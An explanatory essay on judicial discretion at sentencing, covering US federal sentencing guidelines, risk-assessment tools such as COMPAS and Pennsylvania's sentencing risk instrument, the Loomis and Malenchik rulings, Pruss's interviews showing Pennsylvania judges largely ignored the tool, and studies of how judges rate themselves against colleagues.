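# How judges see their own discretion, and how they receive sentencing guidelines and algorithmic tools

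## Judicial discretion and the two ways of limiting it

Judicial discretion is a judge's freedom to choose among the outcomes the law permits in a case. In criminal courts it matters most at sentencing, when a judge decides how to punish a convicted person, and at bail hearings, when a judge decides whether to release or jail someone awaiting trial. Legislatures and court administrators have tried to narrow this freedom in two ways. They have issued sentencing guidelines, published rules that recommend a sentence or range for a type of offence and offender. They have also given judges information, such as statistical predictions about the defendant or searchable records of the sentences other judges imposed in similar cases.

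*The Judicial Discretion of Justice Aharon Barak* (Bendor and Segal, 2011) sets out the view of Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, that judges have discretion only where the law allows two or more lawful answers. A case can require careful thought and still have only one lawful answer, just as two doctors may weigh the same symptoms with equal care and reach different diagnoses, of which at most one is right. Bendor and Segal think that most legal disputes are like this. Sentencing, however, usually allows more than one lawful answer. If a statute permits anything from six months to three years, one judge can choose twelve months and another eighteen for the same theft without either making a legal mistake.

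Lawyers also use "discretion" to mean the protection that a trial judge's decision has from being overturned by higher courts. Christie (1986), in *An Essay on Discretion*, borrows an example from the legal scholar Maurice Rosenberg. In a 1940 college football game, a confused official gave Cornell five attempts to score where the rules allow four, and Cornell won on the fifth. Everyone agreed that the official was wrong, but nobody had the power to correct him. Sentencing judges have a good deal of this protection too. Under the test in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), an appeal court considers whether the judge explained the sentence, kept to the facts in the record and avoided irrelevant or improper factors, not whether it would have imposed the same sentence.

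### Why sentencing leaves so much open

The Wisconsin Supreme Court lists four aims of punishment: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping the offender away from the public. These aims often conflict. A nineteen-year-old who has badly hurt someone, but has since found work and stopped drinking, may deserve a long sentence on retributive grounds but do better with a short one. The judge has to decide which aim takes priority when the law does not rank them.

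Statutory ranges are also wide. The defendant in the Indiana Supreme Court case *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property, which carried six months to three years. He also admitted to being a habitual offender, which required the judge to add one and a half to four and a half years. The total could therefore be anywhere from two to seven and a half years. The judge chose six years, with two of them suspended and spent on probation. Indiana's legislature had listed eleven circumstances that count against an offender and eleven that count in his favour, but it allowed judges to consider others. Drafters cannot foresee every circumstance that might matter, such as a thief having returned the goods before anyone missed them or being the only carer for a disabled parent.

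Judges can come to see this freedom as part of their job. Governments and voters choose them largely for their judgment. They pronounce sentences to defendants in person and give reasons in their own names, so they are personally responsible in a way that a clerk applying a tariff is not. Judicial independence also means that no outsider directs the decision in a particular case. A legislature is entitled to set penalties in advance, but a judge who has just lost some discretion may still feel the loss as interference. Legal doctrine reinforces this attitude. The Wisconsin Supreme Court describes individualized sentencing as a "cornerstone" of the state's criminal law, and its chief justice added in a separate opinion that trial judges earn deference because they see the defendant's demeanour for themselves.

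Reformers see the same freedom as a source of disparity, in which similar offenders receive different sentences for similar offences, for instance because different judges heard their cases. Even conscientious, unbiased judges will produce disparity, while staying within the law, if they rank the aims of punishment differently. Bias may add to the disparity, and judges' written reasons may not reveal that bias. *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (Pruss 2021) describes an experiment in which the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges fictitious cases, varying how strongly precedent supported the defendant and how likeable the defendant seemed. The defendant's legally irrelevant personal traits predicted the rulings better than the precedents did, yet the judges' written reasons cited only legal principles. The experiment concerned rulings on law,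 where judges have less latitude than in sentencing.

Christie observes that other people's discretion tends to make us uneasy because we do not like to be bound by their best judgment. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, groups judges with police officers, teachers and social workers. All of them apply general policy to particular people, and the public expects them both to treat everyone alike and to respond to each person's circumstances. Treating people more uniformly leaves less room to respond to their circumstances, and Green does not think any neutral formula determines the right balance.

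### How a guideline works

The US federal guidelines are the best-known attempt to shift that balance towards equal treatment. They use a grid with 43 rows, one for each level of offence seriousness, and six columns for criminal history. Each of the 258 boxes gives a range in months. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025), the agency that writes the guidelines, robbery starts at offence level 20. If nothing else about the robbery raises or lower the level, and the defendant's record falls in category I, the lowest, the range is 33 to 41 months.

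Small changes in the facts move the defendant to a different box in the grid. If he brandished a gun, the offence rises five levels, to 25, and the range becomes 57 to 71 months. If he then accepts responsibility, for example by pleading guilty and admitting what he did, the judge may take off two levels, which gives 46 to 57 months. An unarmed robber at level 20 with the worst criminal history faces 70 to 87 months. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reorganised the surrounding rules with effect from November 2026, but its *Sentencing Options* (2026) confirms that the new provision incorporates the existing table. The range in the first box spans eight months, compared with the five and a half years open to Malenchik's judge.

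How much a range like this constrains a judge depends on its legal force. Suppose the judge in the unarmed robbery case wants to impose 24 months. That would be a departure, a sentence outside the range the guidelines recommend.

- Under a *binding* guideline the judge may depart only if the case fits a narrow exception, and an appeal court can overturn the sentence if it does not.
- Under a *presumptive* guideline the judge must stay within the range unless he or she gives a reason for leaving it.
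- Under an *advisory* guideline the judge must work out the range and consider it, and may then choose 24 months.

The federal guidelines were binding until a Supreme Court decision in 2005 made them advisory. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) explains that judges still start from the grid, then consider seven factors set by Congress and must arrive at a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes of punishment. If those factors lead to a sentence outside the guideline range, federal lawyers call it a variance. Judges varied in about 33 per cent of sentences in 2024. The U.S. Sentencing Commission notes that appeal courts still review sentences for unreasonableness and may presume a sentence inside the range to be reasonable, which makes such a sentence safer on appeal.

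### How a risk tool works

A risk tool uses statistics to turn facts such as age and prior convictions into a score for the chance of reoffending or missing court. At sentencing, the judge usually sees the score in a pre-sentence report, a background report on the defendant that a probation officer normally writes. The following tool is invented, but the simpler real ones work in much the same way.

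| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | 2 |
| Prior convictions | 1 each, up to 3 |
| Failed an earlier period of probation | 2 |
| No job | 1 |

Its designers checked old records and found that within two years police rearrested 15% of people who scored 0 to 2, 35% of those who scored 3 to 5, and 60% of those who scored 6 to 8. They label these bands low, medium and high risk. A 23-year-old defendant with a job, two prior convictions and a failed probation gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points, and the report describes him as high risk. If he had committed the same offence at 25, he would have scored 4 and been medium risk. The score does not take into account how serious the offence was.

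The score also describes a group. Sixty in a hundred people with such scores were rearrested, but a judge can't tell from the score whether this defendant will be. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes the state's corrections department as saying that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten. A judge's decision to go against a risk tool's recommendation is usually called an override.

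Most tools now in use rely on older statistical methods. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one real-world example of advanced machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, a common American bail tool, uses nine factors, and its designers appear to have taken the weights from a standard regression and rounded them to whole numbers. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen person who went on to offend or miss court as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A systematic review of six bail tools found moderate accuracy, with values between 0.64 and 0.73.

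Designers must choose where each risk label begins, and they cannot derive that choice from statistics. If the high band in the invented tool started at 7 points, the 23-year-old would become medium risk. A lower cutoff puts more people who would not reoffend in the high band, while a higher one leaves out more people who would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of cutoff as a normative judgment about which error is worse.

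They also explain why a judge might reasonably disagree with a score. The tool's prediction, *f*(*X*), depends only on the recorded facts *X*, such as age and criminal record. The judge's own prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is information the judge can see but the tool's records lack, such as remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or aspects of the defendant's manner that mean nothing. Defenders of discretion emphasize *U*, while critics emphasize *ε*. A judge in the courtroom takes in both at once and cannot reliably tell them apart. Either prediction is also only one part of the decision, since the judge may care about deterrence or what the defendant deserves.

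### A rule and a prediction

A guideline range of 33 to 41 months prescribes what the judge ought to do. A sentence of 24 months conflicts with it, and where the guideline has legal force, a dissatisfied party can appeal. A predicted reoffending risk of 60 in 100 is compatible with any sentence. Three judges can all accept the figure as true, yet one may see it as a reason for prison, another may see it as a reason for drug treatment, and the third may think the crime too minor for either. A score can narrow discretion only by influencing the judge, so its effect depends on whether the judge pays attention to it. The same is true of a sentencing database, which shows a pattern in past sentences without recommending a sentence.

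Legislators can close this gap by writing a score into a rule. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed state laws that had done so to varying degrees by 2016. Kentucky required judges to consider the results of a risk and needs assessment, but the score remained information for the judge. Oklahoma required an assessment of the risk of reoffending to determine whether an offender was eligible for community punishment, so the score affected which sentences were available. The legal force comes from the statute, and the same points table could be used under either law.

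Pruss argues that risk tools are less neutral than this picture suggests, even when the judge is free to ignore them. Her argument has two parts, and the first concerns legal formalism, the doctrine that laws have a single correct meaning which a judge can discover and apply almost mechanically. The legal realists of the early twentieth century replied that judges cannot decide cases this way and should not try. A risk tool gives the same output for the same inputs, even if the world or the defendant's situation has changed. Pruss reasons that anyone who uses one to remove discretion and make sentences consistent is assuming that correct outcomes follow mechanically from principles and facts, and so brings formalism back without defending it.

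Predictive tools also raise a question about the purpose of punishment. Courts traditionally keep guilt and sentence separate. A tool that predicts rearrest brings possible future guilt into the sentence for a present crime, partly through facts such as education and family ties that have no bearing on blame. This makes sense if punishment is meant to control crime, but much less if it is meant to match what the offender deserves. Using the tool therefore involves taking a view about the purpose of punishment, even if every prediction is accurate and free of racial bias.

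The point about purpose is the stronger of the two. Designers chose to measure the chance of rearrest, and the pre-sentence report has no comparable number for what the offender deserves. The charge of formalism is harder to sustain when a score is only information for the judge, because a forecast of rearrest is not an interpretation of a statute, and a judge can read it without agreeing to be governed by it. The charge is stronger where a score triggers a result, but then the federal grid looks at least as mechanical. Pruss anticipates this comparison and replies that guidelines fall outside the debate about formalism because they belong wholly to sentencing, which legal philosophers have mostly left to the judge's personal discretion. That seems a weak reason to exempt them, since her worry is about mechanical decisions. She is more persuasive when she notes that the federal commission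 let criminal history count but excluded traits such as age, however well they predict reoffending. She also concedes that judges were guessing at the risk of reoffending long before anyone computed it, and that how much scores change their reasoning is an empirical question.

### Why courts in Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores

Two state supreme courts have ruled that a sentencing judge may consider such scores because the judge remains free to decide. In Malenchik's case, the probation department had used the LSI-R, a widely used questionnaire on criminal history, work, family, companions and attitudes. He scored 41, in the high-risk category, and the judge mentioned it twice at the hearing. The Indiana Supreme Court held that assessment tools may inform the judge's decision but do not replace it, and that judges should consider the scores where possible. It rejected the view of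 an Indiana appeal court, which had written in an earlier case that a standardized score "undercuts the trial court's responsibility to craft an appropriate, individualized sentence". A score could help a judge decide whether to suspend a sentence, what conditions to attach to probation and what treatment to order, but it could not itself count as an aggravating circumstance or fix the length of a sentence.

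In the same opinion, the court repeated its disapproval of any attempt to make a sentence result from "some algorithm based on the number and definition of crimes". That phrase fairly describes a strict guideline grid. The Indiana judges thus rejected a formula that would compute the sentence but welcomed one that computed a fact about the offender. This distinction is not as sharp as it sounds, because a decision to suspend a whole sentence determines whether someone goes to prison.

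Eric Loomis raised the harder constitutional questions. Wisconsin prosecutors believed that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, which together carried up to seventeen and a half years. His pre-sentence report included high scores on all three scales of COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates risk from one to ten. The report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The trial judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

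Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said he could not check the accuracy of the scores, because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores described a group, although he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that they took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him on each point. It said that he could at least verify the answers about his criminal history that went into the tool, and that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate. On individual sentencing, the court expected judges to use their discretion in weighing each defendant's score, and it thought that more information would help them fit the sentence to the person.

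The court set conditions on using the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions, including that studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. The court also conceded that prediction is a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence because punishment has other aims, a point close to Pruss's second. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may *consider* a score but not *rely* on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's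 strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect Loomis's due process rights, and the court's conditions are weaker than they look. The court accepted that the score had not been determinative largely because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. Nobody can test such a statement, and a judge may sincerely believe it and be mistaken. Requiring independent support doesn't help much either, because in a close case the ordinary factors will support both prison and probation, so a judge swayed by the score can always point to other reasons. Judges with wider discretion can meet this requirement more easily.

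Green sees the same reasoning in policy well beyond the courts. He examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that they make doubtful tools acceptable by promising that a person will catch the errors, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Green worries that officials will defer too much to the tools, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and the freedom that made the scores lawful in Indiana and Wisconsin also allows judges to ignore them.

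## Pennsylvania: judges who defend their discretion and ignore a risk tool

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its sentencing commission, the agency that writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to produce a risk tool for judges. The Associated Press, in *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, reported that lawmakers wanted to curb a rising prison population by finding offenders who could safely receive a punishment other than prison. The commission took nine years to adopt a tool, and by then it had removed almost everything the tool would have shown judges. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, found that hardly any of the judges she interviewed used it, though most said they followed the state's guidelines.

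### Five drafts

The 2010 law called for a tool "to help determine the appropriate sentence within the limits established by law". It also permitted the more modest use of alerting judges to cases that needed a fuller assessment before sentencing. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published its first draft in April 2015, three more in April 2017, April 2018 and November 2018, and a fifth, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument*, in 2019. It scheduled nineteen public hearings on the five drafts.

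Pruss counts more than a hundred pieces of testimony between 2017 and 2019, nearly all of it hostile. Many critics objected to the data. Some early drafts of the tool included the defendant's county as a factor. The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* (2020) notes that Black Pennsylvanians are much more likely to live in Philadelphia and Allegheny County, which have many police officers, while white Pennsylvanians are much more likely to live in rural counties with no full-time police force of their own. Two people who behave alike can therefore end up with different criminal records. WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019) covers a hearing at which Nyssa Taylor, a lawyer for the ACLU of Pennsylvania, called the latest version a "racist tool". Probation officers complained that the tool would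 add to their work, and the state bar association's delegates voted unanimously to recommend rejecting it.

Campaigners also defended judicial discretion. In a post shortly before the final vote, Taylor wrote that judges should have the authority to assess future risk case by case, without a one-size-fits-all tool. Judges later made much the same argument to Pruss.

Another dispute was about the tool's accuracy. WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018) quotes the Reverend Gregory Holston, who ran an interfaith campaign group, comparing its high-risk predictions to a coin flip. The commission later published the counts behind his complaint, from the records of 45,852 past offenders.

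| What the offenders did | Labelled low risk | Labelled high risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 19,431 | 10,967 | 30,398 |
| Reoffended | 3,507 | 11,947 | 15,454 |
| All | 22,938 | 22,914 | 45,852 |

Of the people the tool labelled high risk, 52 per cent reoffended, which is the coin flip Holston referred to. The commission replied that the tool had labelled 77 per cent of those who reoffended as high risk. Both percentages count the same 11,947 people, but as shares of different groups. A judge sentencing a defendant labelled high risk needs the first figure, because nobody yet knows whether that defendant will reoffend.

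The comparison with a coin is unfair to the tool. If the high-risk label had been assigned by coin toss, about 34 per cent of the people with that label would have reoffended, the same rate as in the whole table. The tool separated a group with a reoffending rate of 52 per cent from one with a rate of 15 per cent. Mark Bergstrom, the commission's executive director, offered a weaker defence when he called accuracy of about 66 per cent pretty good for a tool of this kind (Vogt, 2020, *Coin Toss*). Predicting that nobody in the commission's table would reoffend would also have been right 66 per cent of the time.

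### How the score works

The adopted version of the tool, set out in the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, uses seven facts: the defendant's age and sex, the number and types of earlier convictions, the type of the current offence, whether the defendant has several current convictions, and any juvenile record. The commission chose them by studying 131,055 people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It counted people as reoffending if police arrested them again within three years and the arrest led to a conviction.

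Each fact adds points, and the total runs from 0 to 18. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. Being male adds 1 point. Software adds up the points when court staff prepare the guideline form for sentencing, and the judge sees only a short note on that form.

| Total points | Category | Share of offenders | Note on the judge's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Low risk | about 18% | "Additional Information" |
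| 5 to 11 | Typical risk | about 78% | "NA" |
| 12 to 18 | High risk | about 4% | "Additional Information" |

A 20-year-old woman gets 5 points for her age, which already makes her a typical risk, and a man of the same age starts with 6. Neither can be classified as low risk, however minor the offence. A 50-year-old man starts with 1 point and can add three more and still be low risk. The weighting makes statistical sense because young people reoffend more often. But lawmakers wanted the tool to help find people who could safely avoid prison, and it cannot classify anyone under 21 as low risk.

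The note prompts judges to find out more before sentencing, usually by ordering a pre-sentence report. It is advisory, and the commission expressly rejects any use of the tool to increase punishment.

### What the judge lost

The third draft, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), would have given judges far more information. Nine of its ten scales estimated the chance of any reoffending, each for a different level of offense seriousness, and the tenth estimated the chance of a crime against a person, such as assault. Judges would have had to consider a summary page with the defendant's score, the facts behind it, and figures on the prediction's accuracy. The commission did not intend them to treat the score as a reason for a longer or shorter sentence.

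The commission then dropped the scale for crimes against a person. Few offenders committed such crimes again, and many of those whom the scale labelled high risk never did. Master's students at Carnegie Mellon University, who reviewed the tool at the commission's request, advised against using even its low-risk predictions, and the commission agreed. Dropping the scale was a reasonable response to a poor predictor, but it removed the prediction closest to what judges cared about. Most of the judges Pruss interviewed did not treat the general chance of reoffending as central to their decisions. They were more interested in whether a defendant was becoming violent, had a job or used drugs.

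The students also thought the high-risk label was wrong too often. They advised the commission to stop using the label and, separately, to raise its threshold from 10 points to 12. The commission kept the label but raised the threshold. This reduced the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk, but it also cut the share of offenders given the label from roughly 16 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The commission acknowledged that the tool would therefore prompt judges to seek more information about far fewer people.

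The bar association proposed a more drastic change: hiding the scores from judges and changing court rules so that probation offices could prepare pre-sentence reports without waiting for a judge's order. It argued that judges didn't need to see the scores if the aim was to get them more reports. The commission adopted only the first half of the proposal. It removed the summary page and every risk label, but left the courts to arrange for reports themselves.

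Hiding the labels addressed the fear that judges would punish "high-risk" people more severely, but it also kept judges from seeing who was rated low-risk. The commission cited research showing that judges tend to overestimate risk at sentencing. If they do, a "low risk" label was perhaps the most useful information the tool could have provided. About 18 per cent of offenders fall in the low category and 4 per cent in the high one, so roughly four in five of the notes concern low-risk people, but the form uses the same words for both groups. One judge told Pruss that people might read the note as a sign that the defendant was dangerous, which would usually be wrong.

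Under the fifth draft, the form would still have recommended a specific document to judges. For anyone outside the typical category, this was a risk-needs-responsivity report, which assesses how much supervision a person needs, what treatment would help and how best to deliver it. The commission expected to recommend about 9,750 of these assessments a year. Taylor objected that the plan added an untested second tool, and that county assessments already counted factors like education, unemployment and "financial problems" against people. Probation offices were short of staff and money. The AI Now Institute (2019), which studies the social effects of AI, also submitted comments on the plan with a law centre at New York University. The final version replaced the named report with the vague "Additional Information". Yet judges told Pruss that an assessment of risks and needs was one of the things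 they would have liked to see.

Critics also won some changes that improved the score without removing anything from the form. The commission stopped using the defendant's county to calculate the score, and it switched from predicting arrests, as earlier drafts had, to predicting convictions, because arrests partly reflect where police patrol. These changes might have made judges more willing to trust the score if the commission had not decided to hide it.

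The commission refused to drop the point for being male, which Taylor called explicit sex discrimination. In its data, 35 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women reoffended, and ignoring sex would have made the predictions for women less accurate. Under the cutoffs then in use, it would have cut the share of women rated low risk from 30.5 to 17.3 per cent and raised the share rated high risk from 7.9 to 14 per cent. The results for men would not have changed.

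Pennsylvania already had a stronger rule about pre-sentence reports than the new note. A judge who sentences without a report must give a reason on the record if the defendant is under 21, is a first-time offender or could be imprisoned for a year or more. Even so, the commission found that judges ordered reports in less than a third of all cases, so an advisory note would probably not have achieved more.

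The commission adopted the tool by seven votes to two in September 2019. The ACLU of Pennsylvania told its supporters that the tool was still biased but far better than earlier versions, partly because judges would no longer see the labels. A week after the vote, members of the Pennsylvania General Assembly introduced *HB1799* (2019), a bill to repeal the 2010 mandate. The mandate stayed in place, and the tool took effect on 1 July 2020.

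### What judges did with the note

Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15 of them. Five sat in Philadelphia, four in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and two each in Delaware, Dauphin and York counties. She also interviewed three probation officers and four current or former members of the commission's staff. That makes 22 people, although her abstract gives the total as 23. The interviews with judges lasted from half an hour to two hours. She asked how they chose sentences, when they ordered pre-sentence reports and what they did when the tool recommended more information.

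Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Five judges called the tool "useless" or "worthless". Most judges ignored it because they had no use for it. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in more serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half did not find the reports themselves helpful. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, a report contained information a judge could get by talking to the defendant.

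Following the note could also do harm, because a report can take 60 days or more to prepare and a low-risk defendant often faces only a short sentence. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks on the advice of a computer program. Most of the notes concern low-risk people, so a judge who followed every note could have lengthened detention for many of the people the tool was supposed to help. A probation officer who had feared a surge in requests for reports told Pruss it was a relief when the surge never came.

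Many judges knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the note appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. All but two had at least one mistaken belief, such as that the tool showed them scores or that they had to do something to make it run. The tool's scope was also easy to misunderstand. Pruss herself writes that it applies only after a trial or an open plea, meaning a guilty plea without an agreed sentence, but the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* do not list negotiated pleas among their exclusions.

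The commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, and its staff told Pruss that the pandemic derailed their information campaign. Better timing might not have helped much, because judges may not give training their full attention. One judge was attending an online training session in the background during an interview.

Fifteen volunteers are a small sample, and they may not be typical. Pruss thinks judges who knew about risk tools were more likely to agree to an interview and to refer her to similar colleagues, and some judges declined because they knew nothing about the tool. This suggests that the state's other judges used the tool even less. The evidence is the judges' own descriptions of their behaviour, but they had little reason to exaggerate their ignorance, and several were ashamed of it.

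The commission's records also suggest that the tool had little effect. Pruss reports that the commission's initial analysis, presented in 2021, found no change in how often judges ordered pre-sentence reports after the tool came into force. The pandemic disrupted the courts during the tool's first year, which could have hidden a small effect. But the records and the interviews have different weaknesses, so a large effect would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

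### How the judges spoke about discretion

Almost all the judges described their own discretion as a strength, and many criticised how other judges used theirs. One said within the first ten seconds of an interview that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Another complained that the legislature was trying to narrow judges' options. This judge thought judges held their positions because they had shown some ability to think broadly, and that nobody would need them if a computer program could do the work. About half worried that a risk tool would make them overlook the defendant's humanity. Judges commonly thought that a tool might help younger colleagues but that experienced judges could do without one.

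Nine judges said, without Pruss asking, that judges don't want anyone to tell them what to do, but none of the nine thought this was true of themselves. Seven judges said their sentencing was better than other judges', calling it "different", "atypical" or even pleasantly "shocking" to defendants.

Pruss's interview guide has no question on either subject, so these two counts include only judges who raised it themselves, and others may have felt the same. The seven may also include judges who called their sentencing unusual without claiming it was better, because Pruss's list of themes puts both in a single category, "different or unusual/better". The other count is more striking, since nine of the 15 judges saw stubbornness as a trait of their profession but not of themselves. Some of them may really have been exceptions, because people who agree to discuss a risk tool are probably more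 open to advice than most, but with so many exempting themselves, some were probably mistaken. Psychologists have examined such self-ratings in larger groups of judges.

The same judges were much more accepting of outside guidance than these remarks suggest. Several criticised Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, but few opposed them. Most thought consistency mattered and said they complied. More than half wanted additional information when sentencing. Some asked for evidence on which sentences reduce reoffending, some wanted to see the calculation behind the risk score, and one would have preferred the words "high, moderate, or low", which the commission had removed.

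Pruss did not compare what the judges said about guidelines with their sentencing records. A judge may think a sentence complies when the commission would call it a departure, or may remember sentences within the range more readily than those outside it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that judges accepted the guidelines in principle, but weaker evidence that they followed them.

### Why they ignored it

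Pruss's interviews with judges only partly fit algorithm aversion, the usual explanation when professionals ignore a tool. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's advice even where it predicts better than a person. Judges doubted that anyone could turn a person's life into a number, and some suspected that arrest records would make the tool unfair to minorities. But they mostly raised these doubts later in the interviews, when Pruss asked about concerns. A small majority supported risk tools at some stage of criminal justice, though not necessarily at sentencing. Four were enthusiastic about them, but only one of the four regularly consulted the commission's tool.

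One of the enthusiasts preferred the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a more detailed assessment that some counties include in their pre-sentence reports, and called it "shinier and faster". Supporters and sceptics of risk tools behaved in almost the same way, and the note contained no prediction for a judge to distrust, so distrust cannot explain much of the behaviour.

Judges may also have ignored the tool because they feared deskilling, the loss of their professional skill or standing to a tool, or because they feared that managers would use it to watch them. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin found that police and court staff resisted predictive tools because of such fears. The judge who did not want to be a robot clearly had some sympathy with them, and several judges in Philadelphia disliked anything meant to limit their discretion.

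Pruss saw no sign that anyone used the tool to monitor judges, although the rules gave judges some reason to feel watched. When the note appears on the form, the judge must record whether the court received and considered further information, and the court sends the form electronically to the commission. Judges who could not find the note are unlikely to have felt watched because of it.

The guidelines provide a better test of whether judges were mainly protecting their discretion. Both the guidelines and the tool are advisory, but the guidelines recommend the sentence itself, while the tool recommends finding out more before choosing one. If judges were mainly protecting their discretion, they should have resisted the guidelines more, but they reported following the guidelines and ignoring the tool. The comparison isn't perfect, because judges had lived with the guidelines for years and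 may have resented them at first. Ignoring the tool also had no consequences for them, so a judge who feared deskilling would have behaved the same way as one who had never noticed the note.

Pruss blames the organisations around the judges. Each county had its own habits about ordering pre-sentence reports and its own view of what belonged in them. Years of public opposition had led the commission to choose a less controversial purpose for the tool, which was to influence whether judges ordered a report, but judges did not want to change that practice. The courts and the commission then failed to tell judges what the tool was for. Unlike the other two theories, this explains why judges who liked data and followed guidelines ignored a tool that required so little of them.

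Pruss's three causes probably did not matter equally. The two judges who knew about the note and consulted it never changed a decision because of it. Two judges are a small sample, but their experience suggests that more training would have produced judges who understood the tool and still had no use for it. The tool's uselessness therefore seems a more important cause than the lack of training. Pruss also calls the judges' behaviour a form of professional resistance. That term fits the judges who rejected the tool, but "neglect" would better describe much of what she found, because other judges barely knew the tool existed.

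Her explanation also can't be completely separated from how judges see themselves. A judge who finds a report useless because talking to the defendant provides the same information may be right that the county's reports are thin, but is also expressing confidence in their own ability to read the defendant. Even where the reports included a detailed risk assessment, judges said that a report never "dramatically changed" their minds about a sentence. More judges might have read a better tool's results and still given the same sentences. The interviews can't show whether they would have, because Pennsylvania never gave judges the fuller version of the commission's tool.

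Pruss discloses that she regularly contributes to campaigns against the use of such technology in criminal justice. She had attended rallies held by the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a group that had testified against the tool, and she paid two of its members to help her design the interviews. One had been in prison and worried that the tool would make judges ignore people's circumstances, so Pruss added questions about judges' concerns. This may be one reason so many judges talked about humanity.

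But she also reports the views of enthusiasts, including a judge who said that critics had deliberately misrepresented risk tools as racist. Her main finding, that judges ignore the tool, also weakens campaigners' predictions that it would do serious damage. Her politics show more in her conclusion that states should abolish risk tools because they consume scarce resources and achieve almost nothing. Pennsylvania's experience supports this conclusion only for a tool whose designers had removed nearly everything a judge might use. She relies on studies from other states for the wider claim.

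### The tool since then

The tool remains in force. The 2010 mandate is still in the Pennsylvania Statutes for 2026, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing lists the tool as effective since July 2020. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) draws on the public testimony to advise policymakers elsewhere, recommending thoughtful engagement with the public, transparent methods and rigorous checks on procedure. Pennsylvania's commission had already done much of the first two by publishing its methods, commissioning an outside review and revising its drafts in response to testimony. A judge chaired the commission throughout the last three drafts, but it settled on a purpose that the judges Pruss met did not share.

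The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* requires the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to check the tool's predictions every three years, and the commission has published a revalidation study. Revalidation compares scores with what offenders later did. It can show whether the tool still predicts reconviction, but not whether judges read the note.

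## How judges rate themselves against other judges

Most of the judges Pruss interviewed in Pennsylvania thought judges in general were stubborn but did not see themselves that way. Interviews with fifteen volunteers cannot show how common that attitude is, but when larger groups of American judges ranked themselves against their colleagues, nearly all placed themselves in the better half.

### Ranking the judges in the room

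Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle preliminary hearings and some civil cases in the US federal courts. After remarking that higher courts rarely overturn magistrate judges, the researchers asked the judges to imagine a ranking of "all of the magistrate judges currently in this room" by how often higher courts had overturned them during their careers, and to say which quarter they would fall into (Guthrie 2007, *Misjudging*, gives the wording). Of the 155 who answered, 87.7 per cent put themselves in the half with fewer reversals.

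The same three researchers later asked 36 administrative law judges, who decide disputes for government agencies, to compare themselves with the other judges at their conference on skills that included the ability to "avoid racial prejudice in decisionmaking".

| What the judges ranked | Judges answering | Best quarter | Second quarter | Worse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reversal rate | 155 | 56% | 32% | 12% |
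| Avoiding racial prejudice | 36 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Assessing whether witnesses are credible | 36 | 25% | 58% | 17% |
| Helping the parties to settle | 36 | 31% | 56% | 14% |

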